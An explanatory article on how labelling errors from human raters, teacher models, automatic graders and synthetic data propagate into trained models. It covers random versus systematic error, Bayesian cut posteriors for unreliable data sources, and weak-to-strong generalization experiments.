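# How errors spread when AI systems learn from other models, human raters and synthetic data

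## What does it mean for a model to learn from a source that makes mistakes?

Error propagation in machine learning is the spread of mistakes into an AI model's behaviour from the people, programs and texts that train it. Every model depends on such sources, and all of them contain mistakes. A model may repeat a source's mistakes or end up more accurate than the source. A bad source can also damage what the model learned from a good one.

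This subject matters more now that developers use models to write and label training data for other models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating such data for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 4.9 million hours of graphics-processor time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) adds that people may one day have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and that their judgements will then contain errors that nobody catches.

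### How training sets the weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. A program feeds the model an example, such as a question with a label (the answer the source supplied). The model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The program computes a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next example.

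This procedure does not check whether a label is true. A wrong label makes the wrong answer more probable, just as a right label makes the right answer more probable. A wrong label can even have a stronger effect, because labels that contradict what a model has already learned correctly tend to be ones it considers improbable. The push on the raw score that the model computes for a label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that label, so a label at 0.01 gets about ten times as strong a push as one at 0.9.

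Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and continues training on a much smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its score.

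Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers published every stage of its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text, then on selected documents in two shorter stages. To produce the reasoning version, they trained the same weights further on model-written worked solutions, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning.

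### Where the labels come from

Human raters write answers, label examples, or choose the better of two answers. Developers often use many such choices to train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. Misreading is a common mistake among raters. SemCor, a standard dataset for training programs to distinguish a word's senses, consists of text in which people marked words with their dictionary meanings. If an annotator misread the "bank" of a river as a financial institution and tagged it that way, the dataset would contain a wrong label.

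A model can also do the labelling. It is then called the teacher, the model trained on its output is the student, and the method is called distillation. Developers usually pick a teacher that is more capable than the student, though Burns and colleagues deliberately used a less capable one. *Pseudo2Real* (2025) gives an example of a student repeating its teacher's mistake. A speech-recognition model transcribed "said" as "side" in accented recordings, and the student trained on its transcripts wrote "side" when "said" came up in a test recording.

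Automatic graders mark answers during reinforcement learning, for instance by comparing them with a stored solution or by running a program against tests. They apply their rules literally, so a grader that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examined four graders for mathematics and found that one accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed a deviation of one part in ten thousand. Some configurations accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added.

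The last kind of source is synthetic text, which a model writes and which becomes training data through developers or the open web. Its mistakes are often fluently written. A program that expands an encyclopaedia article into new training documents can add a claim that the article never made, and *It's All Training* (2026) warns that the teacher model's inventions then reach the student model unless someone checks the text against its source. This can happen without anyone intending it. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how websites in small languages fill up with faulty machine translations, which AI developers later collect as samples of the language.

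*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports error rates for one method of generating pretraining text. Factual errors appeared in 1.81% of the real documents, 15.09% of the synthetic documents from a smaller run and 8.65% of those from a larger run. The original paper, *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), explains that a language model judged 10,000 documents of each kind. That model makes mistakes too, which affects the exact percentages, but the gap between real and synthetic documents is wide.

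A gold label comes from a trusted source, and researchers treat it as correct. A weak label comes from a cheaper source that they know makes mistakes. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, for example, the weak labels are a small model's predictions on questions it had not trained on.

Labels that researchers treat as "gold" can still be wrong, so a model may be marked wrong for a correct answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports an experiment in which a recent language model relabelled SemCor and three older systems were retrained on it with nothing else changed. They gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled, although systems of this kind had seemed for a decade to have reached their limit. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that collected answers a model had apparently got wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. It found that 16.4% of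 them were correct, because the gold answers were incomplete or the comparison with them had failed.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose two annotators each label 100 yes-or-no questions, 10 of which are trick questions. The careless annotator understands every question but mislabels about one in ten at random. The misled annotator is fooled by all 10 trick questions and labels the other 90 correctly. Both are about 90% accurate.

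Suppose each annotator labels the list several times, independently of the earlier rounds, and we take the majority answer for each question. After three rounds, the careless annotator's majority answers are wrong on 2.8 questions on average, since a wrong majority requires at least two slips on the same question (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). After five rounds, the average is below one. The misled annotator's majority answers are wrong on 10 questions regardless of the number of rounds.

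Training on a large collection has a similar effect, even if each question occurs only once, because a model learns from what similar questions have in common. If 10,000 of 100,000 questions are tricks, the careless annotator mislabels about 1,000 of the tricks and 9,000 of the rest, so about nine in ten labels are right for both kinds. The average penalty is then lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and if it outputs the more probable answer, it is right every time. The misled annotator mislabels all 10,000 tricks, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives the right answer to a trick question a probability of zero, and more examples only reinforce the wrong rule. Training corrects careless errors only if they affect fewer than half of the labels and there are enough examples for the model to learn the general pattern instead of memorising each label, including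 the wrong ones.

Burns and colleagues tested the same contrast on science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. They took one set of weak labels from a classifier whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly. They made the other by randomly flipping correct labels until both sets were equally accurate. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than those labels, while students trained on the classifier's labels hardly improved on them. The setting was simplified, but the result shows that what a student learns from a set of labels depends on the kind of errors they contain as well as their accuracy.

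Random error is unrelated to the content of the example, while systematic error recurs on examples of a certain kind, so a model can learn it as a rule. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally for graders. Given whether an answer is truly right or wrong, the chance of a random error does not depend on the question or the answer's wording, but the chance of a systematic error does. The grader that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 is an extreme case of systematic error. It rejected all off-by-one answers below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. The overall acceptance rate for such answers, which *Where the Verifier Fails* reports as 16.0%, does not show this pattern and could be mistaken for random error.

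Real sources make both random and systematic errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguous passages and inconsistent judgement among the causes of random error. Its examples of systematic error include a model that always scores higher than people do and one that misreads the style of a particular social group. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, point to biases that also lead people into systematic errors when they evaluate AI output. Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI models, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

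### Copying, correcting and contamination

A student trained on a wrong label may copy the error, as the speech model did with "side". In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), some sets of labels were far more accurate than others. Students returned the label they had trained on for more than 97% of queries, so their accuracy followed that of the labels.

How much a wrong label affects a student model depends partly on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the label is the target, and every update moves the student towards it. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) argues that a common form of reinforcement learning gives some protection against wrong labels. The student produces several transcripts of a recording, the training program scores each against the teacher's label, and only the differences between the scores affect the update. If the teacher wrote a wrong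 word and none of the student's transcripts contains it, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out. Training can reinforce the error only when the student happens to produce it, so the protection is weakest where teacher and student tend to make the same mistake.

The opposite outcome is correction, in which the student gives the right answer where its source gave a wrong one. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports training a base model with 4 billion parameters on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers, then testing it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for a copy trained on correct solutions. The paper attributes the gain to patterns in the solutions, since a long solution with a wrong ending still shows how to set a problem out and work through it. A wrong label on its own has no such patterns, so the result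 doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless.

Finally, contamination occurs when training on an unreliable source degrades what a model had already learned from a reliable one. It differs from copying, which affects the examples that the unreliable source labelled and others like them.

An error from one source can change answers the model learned from another, because training on any source changes the same weights. For example, a model might have only two weights, a and b, and answer question 1 with a + b and question 2 with a. A reliable source has taught it the right answers, 10 and 6, so a = 6 and b = 4. If a weak source then labels question 2 as 8, training on that label alone moves a to 8 and the answer to question 1 to 12, even though the weak source never labeled question 1. If question 1 stays in the training data with its correct label, the weights settle at a = 8 and b = 2, so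 the model copies the error on question 2 but still answers question 1 correctly. A real model has billions of weights and far more room to keep answers separate, but it doesn't record which source set which weight.

Because facts share weights, training a model on correct labels can also make it get other facts wrong. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the code numbers of terms in a catalogue of gene functions. Of the 43 codes it knew before fine-tuning, it began to get 24 wrong during fine-tuning. This was 90% less likely to happen with terms in the fine-tuning set than with terms outside it, much as question 1 was safe while it stayed in the data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) likewise finds that teaching a model new facts makes it forget facts it already knew. However, a wrong answer does not prove that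 the model has lost the fact. According to *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), the model may still recognise the fact but fail to produce it, or may produce it in words that the test does not accept.

A drop in accuracy after training on bad data is weak evidence of contamination unless it is compared with the change after training on good data. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) made that comparison. After further training on text with planted misinformation, one model scored 4.39 points below its starting point on a broad test of knowledge. A copy trained on truthful text instead fell only 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. At least on that test, the additional training itself caused most of the drop, and the falsehoods caused very little.

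Pretraining is the other half of the explanation. A fine-tuned student learns from the new labels, but it also draws on what it learned from its pretraining text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. The two have learned different things, so each can fill gaps in the other. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) show mathematically, for a simplified model, that a student can get the easy features of a task from its teacher and the hard ones from its own pretraining.

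This earlier source is not always the better one. When developers fine-tune a model to bring it up to date, the old knowledge is stale and the new label is right. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) observes that a true update that contradicts a model's prior knowledge looks the same to the model as a false fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining can also produce errors when the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern and occur too rarely to learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model can be expected to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays.

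## When does an unreliable source spoil an estimate built on a reliable one?

Contamination is hard to measure directly in a language model, but statisticians have long studied a simpler version of the problem, estimating an unknown number from a good set of measurements and a poor one. They can calculate exactly when the poor set improves the estimate and when it makes it worse.

### Weighting sources by their precision

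Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate a quantity θ and has 100 measurements from a good instrument and 10,000 from a cheap one. An instrument's variance is the average squared distance of its readings from their long-run average. It is 1 for the good instrument and 4 for the cheap one. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n, so the good instrument's mean, x̄, has variance v₁ = 1/100 = 0.01, and the cheap instrument's mean, ȳ, has variance v₂ = 4/10,000 = 0.0004. If neither instrument reads too high or too low on average, these variances are also the means' expected squared errors.

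The laboratory can combine the means with a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = (1 − w)·x̄ + w·ȳ

variance = (1 − w)²·v₁ + w²·v₂

The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when (1 − w)·v₁ = w·v₂. Each mean's weight should therefore be proportional to its precision, which is one over its variance. The combined estimate then has variance 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

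In the example the precisions are 100 and 2,500, so the mean of the noisier readings gets 2,500/2,600, or 96%, of the weight. The expected squared error falls from 0.01 to 1/2,600, or about 0.0004. One good reading counts for as much as four noisier ones. If the variances are correct and neither source is biased, adding a source never raises the expected error, because a very noisy source gets very little weight.

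### What an unnoticed bias does

Now suppose the cheap instrument reads 0.3 too high on average and nobody knows it. The variances are the same as before, so the laboratory uses the same weights. However, averaging doesn't reduce a bias, and 96% of it passes into the estimate. The expected squared error becomes

0.0004 + (0.96 × 0.3)² ≈ 0.084

This is more than eight times the error of the good mean alone. More cheap readings would make it slightly worse, because the weight on them would approach 1 and the error would approach 0.3² = 0.09. The laboratory would also be far too confident, reporting a 95% interval of about ±0.04 around an estimate that is typically wrong by 0.29.

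Pooling makes the estimate worse when the squared bias exceeds v₁ + v₂. In the example this sum is 0.0104, so the limit is a bias of about 0.10. The limit falls as the reliable data improve. With 1,000 reliable readings instead of 100, a bias of 0.04 would be enough to do harm.

The square root of v₁ + v₂ is also the standard error of the difference between the two means, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. A bias can therefore be large enough to do harm but too small to detect reliably. At a bias of 0.10, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between the instruments only about 17% of the time. At 0.2 it would find one about half the time, but the pooled error would be 0.037, almost four times that of the good mean alone.

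If the laboratory knows that the bias is about 0.3 but not its direction, it can add the squared bias to the cheap mean's squared error, giving 0.0004 + 0.09 = 0.0904. The weight on the cheap mean then drops to 10%, and the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.009. This is only slightly better than ignoring the cheap instrument, since its 10,000 readings are now worth about 11 good ones. If the laboratory also knew the direction, it could subtract the bias and bring the cheap mean's squared error back to 0.0004.

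Discarding poor data also has risks. In *Should data ever be thrown away?*, Tretiak and Ferson (2022) simulated two sets of measurements, one with narrow ranges and one with wide ranges, where every range was certain to contain the true value. Pooling the sets was better than discarding the wide ranges as long as those ranges stayed below a certain width. They add that analysts may drop imprecise data only if the imprecision is unrelated to the value being measured. For example, people with high salaries tend to give vague answers about their pay, so a survey that dropped vague answers would underestimate average pay.

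### How a wrong module shifts a right one

Real models usually have several unknown quantities, and a poor source often adds more. Bayesian statistics handles these unknowns by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over them before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under each possible value gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

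Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, review what happens when a model has linked parts, called modules, and one of them is wrong. In the simplest case, a trusted module connects the data X to a parameter θ. A suspect module connects the data Y to both θ and a further parameter η. The full posterior is then

p(θ, η | X, Y) = p(θ | X, Y) · p(η | θ, Y)

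where the first factor is

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(θ | X) · p(Y | θ)

and

p(Y | θ) = ∫ p(Y | θ, η) · p(η | θ) dη

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The last expression, p(Y | θ), is the feedback term. It is the probability of Y under the suspect module at each value of θ, averaged over the possible values of η. Values of θ that make Y more probable gain weight. This is useful evidence about θ if the suspect module is right, but if the module is wrong, the estimate of θ shifts to compensate for the error.

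The two instruments fit this scheme. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) describes a small good data set centred on θ and a large poor one centred on θ + η, where η is the suspected bias. Suppose the laboratory's prior for η is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and it has no prior opinion about θ. The full posterior then amounts to precision weighting, with v₂ + τ² in place of v₂. If the true bias is 0.3 and the laboratory sets τ to 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.009. If it is wrongly confident that the bias is tiny and sets τ to 0.01, the error is 0.082. The full posterior can therefore cope with a biased source only if the prior allows for a bias of about the right size.

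Feedback can do harm even when every measurement is sound, if the model makes a wrong assumption about how groups differ. Nott and colleagues discuss a model of 100 groups with 10 measurements each, used to estimate how noisy each group's measurements are. The trusted module uses the scatter within each group. The suspect module assumes that the groups' true averages follow a bell curve around zero, but one group has a true average of 10, far outside that curve. Under that assumption, such an average is very improbable unless the group's measurements are extremely noisy, so the full posterior moves towards a noise level that is too high.

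### Cutting the feedback

The cut posterior leaves out the feedback term:

p_cut(θ, η) = p(θ | X) · p(η | θ, Y)

Cutting uses only the trusted data to estimate θ. The suspect module then takes the whole distribution of θ, including its uncertainty, and uses Y to estimate η, so Y is not discarded. In the laboratory example, the estimate of θ would be the good mean, with a standard error of 0.1, and the cheap readings would still give an estimate of their instrument's bias of roughly 0.3, give or take 0.1.

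Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, prove that among all distributions that block the feedback, the cut posterior is as close as possible to the full one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In one of their examples, a large health study records only a substitute for each person's exposure to some hazard, while a small and more careful study records both the substitute and the real exposure. This resembles having a small set of gold labels and a large set of weak ones.

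Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, describe the effect of feedback in real data on human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer from 13 countries. The trusted module estimates each country's infection rate from a survey, and the suspect module predicts cancer cases from those rates with a formula that fits poorly. In the full posterior, the cancer figures distort the estimated infection rates, and the estimated link between infection and cancer differs greatly from the one in the cut posterior. The cut posterior is easier to interpret because it relates cancer to infection rates estimated from the survey alone.

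Cutting protects θ but may make the estimate of η worse. In a simulated example from Pompe and colleagues, the model assumes that a trusted average and the intercept of a line are the same number, θ. In fact the average is 0, and the line has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 1. Their formulas imply that, with enough data, the full posterior converges to θ = 1/3 and a slope of 4/3, while the cut posterior converges to θ = 0 and a slope of 3/2. The cut posterior gets the average right, but its slope is further from the truth because only the slope can adjust to the mismatch.

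Frazier and Nott prove a general version of this protection. If the trusted module is right and the suspect one is clearly wrong, the cut posterior concentrates on the true value of θ as the data grow, while the full posterior concentrates somewhere else. The proof assumes that the analyst has correctly identified the trusted module. If the trusted source is itself biased, the cut posterior keeps that bias.

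A cut discards useful information when the suspect module is sound. In the laboratory example without any bias, the cut estimate has an expected squared error of 0.01, 26 times that of the pooled estimate. Deciding whether to cut is hardest when the bias is about as large as the error from limited data. For this case, Frazier and Nott show that the full posterior has the smallest possible variance but a bias of unknown size. The cut posterior has no bias in θ in large samples, but its variance is at least as large.

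Nott and colleagues say it is still an open question how wrong a module must be before cutting is worthwhile. Analysts can check whether the full and cut posteriors conflict, or compare how well each predicts new data. Cutting is also difficult in practice because the feedback term is often too hard to compute. A common workaround is to draw many values of θ from the trusted module and run a separate simulation of the suspect module for each.

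### Partly cutting the feedback

Semi-modular inference, which Carmona and Nicholls proposed in 2020, gives the suspect source limited influence over θ. When estimating θ, the analyst raises the probability of the suspect data to a power γ between 0 and 1. A γ of 0 gives the cut posterior, and a γ of 1 gives the full posterior. In the laboratory example, a γ of 0.01 would give 10,000 cheap readings the weight of 100.

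Frazier and Nott use a different method, which mixes the two posteriors for θ:

p_ω(θ) = (1 − ω) · p_cut(θ) + ω · p_full(θ)

They let the data choose the weight ω. For a single parameter, one version of their rule is

ω = min{1, (V_cut − V_full) / (m_cut − m_full)²}

where m and V are the mean and variance of θ under each posterior. The numerator is the variance that the suspect data would remove, and the denominator is the squared disagreement between the two estimates. The suspect source thus gets more influence when it has a lot to add and agrees with the trusted one.

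Frazier and Nott tested the rule on 100 good observations and 1,000 suspect ones, of which between 0% and 90% had a shifted error. The full posterior was more accurate than the cut posterior when few observations were shifted, and less accurate when many were. The mixture had a lower error than the cut posterior throughout, though the two were almost equal for a single mean when 90% of the suspect observations were shifted. The average bias never exceeded about 0.16. They had made the problem milder than the example they started from, where the rule nearly always returned the cut posterior.

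They also prove that, under certain conditions, the mixture is at least as accurate as the cut posterior in large samples, however large the bias, provided the bias shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. Accuracy is measured by posterior risk, the expected loss (for example, squared error) of values drawn from the posterior. The main condition is that the extra variance caused by cutting, summed over all directions in which the parameters can vary, is at least twice the extra variance in the direction where it is largest. The mixture is also at least as accurate as the full posterior if the bias is large enough. If the suspect module is grossly wrong, the mixture converges to the cut posterior.

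With one shared parameter there is only one such direction, so the main condition cannot hold. The table shows the consequence in the laboratory example. It gives the expected squared error of four estimates of θ, assuming known variances and no prior opinion about θ.

| Bias of the cheap instrument | Good readings alone (cut) | Precision weighting that ignores the bias | Weighting that allows for the size of the bias | Mixture with ω chosen from the data |
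|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The mixture avoids the large error that pooling produces when the bias is large, and it keeps much of pooling's benefit when there is no bias. At a bias of 0.3, however, it does worse than ignoring the cheap instrument, because the two instruments' means sometimes agree by chance and the rule then gives the cheap one too much weight. Weighting that allows for the bias never does worse than using the good readings alone, but it requires knowing how large the bias is.

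Even where the theorem holds, the mixture's uncertainty intervals are unreliable when ω is above zero, because a bias of unknown size has entered the estimate. The best weight also depends on which parameter the analyst cares about. In data on early Mesopotamian farming, Frazier and Nott found that the rule gave a complete cut when they targeted the main parameter, but weights between 0.2 and 1 when they targeted others.

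### When the learner has no information about quality

Precision weighting requires the variance of each source. If the laboratory doesn't know the variances, it might average all 10,100 readings equally. In the original example this makes almost no difference, because the cheap readings dominate under both methods. But if the cheap readings had a variance of 400 instead of 4, precision weighting would give an expected squared error of 0.008, while the plain average would give 0.039. The plain average's error would be about four times that of the good readings alone, although neither instrument has a bias. A poor source can therefore spoil an estimate through random error alone if the learner weights all data equally.

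Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2026), in *Price of Quality*, study this difference in a harder problem called sparse recovery. The unknown is a long list of numbers, a few of them 1 and the rest 0. Each observation is a randomly weighted sum of the whole list plus noise, and the task is to locate the 1s. Some observations have a low noise variance, σ₁², and a larger number have a higher variance, σ₂².

The agnostic learner has no information about quality and picks the list with the smallest total squared error. The informed learner has the variance of every observation and divides each squared error by that variance before summing, a form of precision weighting. For each learner, Chaabouni and Gamarnik derive a condition on the numbers of good and poor observations that is enough for success. They define the price of quality as the number of poor observations that can replace one good observation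 in that condition.

When noise swamps the signal in all the observations, the prices are approximately

agnostic learner: 2 − σ₁²/σ₂²

informed learner: σ₂²/σ₁²

With variances of 1 and 4, a good observation is worth 1.75 poor ones to the agnostic learner and 4 to the informed one. With variances of 1 and 100, those figures become 1.99 and 100. A good observation is never worth more than 2 poor ones to the agnostic learner, and its worth approaches 1 when the signal is strong in all the observations, whereas its worth to the informed learner can grow without limit. An agnostic learner therefore gains little from paying for better data, because large errors in the poor observations dominate the total it is trying to minimise.

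These results show what is possible with unlimited computing time. Chaabouni and Gamarnik also analyse the LASSO, a fast standard method that favours lists with few non-zero entries. Without information about the quality of each observation, the LASSO needs a certain total number of observations, and good and poor ones count equally towards that total. Only the average noise level matters, not how the noise is distributed among the observations, and that average must not be too high.

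The limit of 2 may be too low. Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove that their conditions are sufficient, but not that the agnostic one is necessary, so a good observation's value to this learner could be higher. A better agnostic learner might also estimate the noise from the data, for instance by giving less weight to observations with unusually large values. All the noise in their model is unbiased, so the results don't cover systematic error. They mention labels from language models as a motivation, but their theorems are about linear models with random inputs.

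### How far this carries over to neural networks

Errors in training labels can also behave like variance or bias. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments overcame randomly flipped labels, which behave like variance, but could learn the classifier's mistakes, which behave like bias.

In one simple case, training on pooled labels is also exactly like taking the plain average in the laboratory example. Suppose a question has 100 gold labels, all "yes", and 10,000 weak labels, of which 70% are "no". As with the careless annotator's labels, a model that fits them gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the labels. "Yes" gets 3,100/10,100, or 31%, so the model answers "no". The gold labels raise the probability of "yes" only from 30% to 31%.

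For questions that only one source has labelled, no such formula exists, because the result depends on how the network generalises. The closest link comes from Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, who extend cut posteriors to models that use a general penalty instead of a probability for the data. The full version is

p(θ, η | X, Y) ∝ p(θ, η) · exp(−ν·L₁(θ) − ν′·L₂(θ, η))

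Here L₁ and L₂ are the total penalties on the trusted and the suspect data, and ν and ν′ set their weights. If the prior is flat, the most probable parameters minimise the weighted sum of the two penalties. Ordinary training of a network on mixed data minimises a sum of the same form, so it resembles the full posterior, with all the feedback left in.

The analogy does not extend to cutting, which requires a parameter θ that the trusted data can estimate alone and that means the same thing in both modules. An ordinary network has no such parameter, because data from all the sources trains the same weights.

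The result of ordinary training also depends on the order of the data, unlike that of Bayesian updating. In the two-weight model described earlier, training on the reliable label and then the weak one spoiled an answer that training on both together preserved. Training on reliable data first is therefore not a cut, because later training can overwrite the result.

A closer imitation would train some weights on reliable data, freeze them, and train only additional weights on the unreliable data. The unreliable data could still change the model's answers, because the new weights affect the same output. The theorems on cut posteriors offer no guarantee for such a network.

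A single weight per source is also too crude for many labelling errors. If an annotator understands some questions but is misled by trick questions, a weight that suits the questions they understand gives them too much influence over the trick ones. Developers who filter or reweight whole data sets by average quality face the same problem.

The contrast between agnostic and informed learners applies only loosely to language models. Chaabouni and Gamarnik give text collected from the web as an example of data whose origin is lost, which leaves the learner agnostic. Labelling each document with its source might help a language model, and a model might also recognise some poor sources by their style. They analyse neither possibility, so their limit of two poor observations for each good one does not establish a rule for training language models.

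## Does a stronger model copy the mistakes of a weaker teacher?

When a student model is trained on another model's labels, nothing in the data marks the wrong ones. If the student reproduced every label, it would be exactly as accurate as its teacher. Yet a student with better pretraining is often more accurate than its teacher, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in December 2023 with an experiment that later theories have tried to explain.

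### The original experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues split a set of gold-labelled questions in half. They fine-tuned a small base model on the first half and used its predictions on the second half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger base model, the student, on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on gold labels to find its ceiling, the accuracy it could reach with reliable labels. All the models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining text, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

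Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches its ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In a side experiment on classifying photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image model from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on gold labels reached 74.9%, which was its ceiling. Its PGR was therefore 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 58%. A mediocre student can have a high PGR because PGR measures accuracy relative to the student's own ceiling.

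The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even when the teacher was tiny compared with the student, and often above 50% for the largest students.

In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it was lower for larger students. Some large students with very weak teachers did worse than they had before fine-tuning. This looks like contamination, since the base models had learned some chess from games in their pretraining text. PGR doesn't show this loss because it measures improvement over the teacher's accuracy, not over the student's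 accuracy before fine-tuning.

The third task was reward modelling, based on the human comparisons used for ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues could not fully explain why it was so much lower than on the language datasets. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it the raters' preferences. This suggests that weak labels may work better when the student's features already represent the task well.

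### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often student and teacher gave the same answer to a test question. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. But agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of the teacher's errors.

A stronger model can copy some of its teacher's mistakes while correcting others. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its student gives the same answer on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 that the teacher got wrong. The two agree on 84 questions, and the student gets 78 right, including 12 that the teacher got wrong. The student is more accurate than its teacher even though it copied 60% of the teacher's errors and added four of its own.

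Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although a larger network can fit a given set of labels more closely. Copying also depended on how long training lasted. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every example once. The student was learning patterns in the teacher's errors that carried over to new questions, not memorising individual labels, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

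Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 points in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires gold labels. Stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels gave only about a third of the 15-point gain.

In a third part of the earlier comparison between randomly flipped labels and a classifier's reproducible errors, Burns and colleagues added random flips to the classifier's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the classifier had been without the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

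They then made artificial weak labels for the language tasks by flipping correct labels according to different rules, always matching a real weak model's error rate. One set had its errors on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and others on the questions where a student trained on correct labels was least or most confident. PGR varied widely between these sets, although all were equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students started copying them much sooner than they copied a real teacher's errors. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving until training ended.

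In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence giving the teacher's verdict, so a student could match the weak labels by repeating it. Average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2%. This matters for human supervision because a model pretrained on human writing has been trained to predict what people would say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because small models' errors may be unusually hard to copy and the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the language tasks.

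A student model can copy its teacher's errors and still retain the correct information. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with gold labels on the base model's internal features was 72% accurate. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. Training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's features, even where its own output was wrong.

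### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a term to the penalty that strengthens the student's own answers:

penalty = (1 − α) · (penalty against the weak label) + α · (penalty against the student's own answer)

The student's own answer is its current prediction, converted to yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student thus learns from the weak labels what the task is before its own answers begin to affect training.

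The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two answers. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 10% and the student gives it 60%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 10%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 77.5%, so the student moves further towards "yes" even though the teacher's label favours "no".

The same arithmetic can also make a student keep a wrong answer when the teacher's label is correct, so on yes-or-no questions the method can help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. The results fit this. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. Smaller students did slightly worse with the method than with ordinary training.

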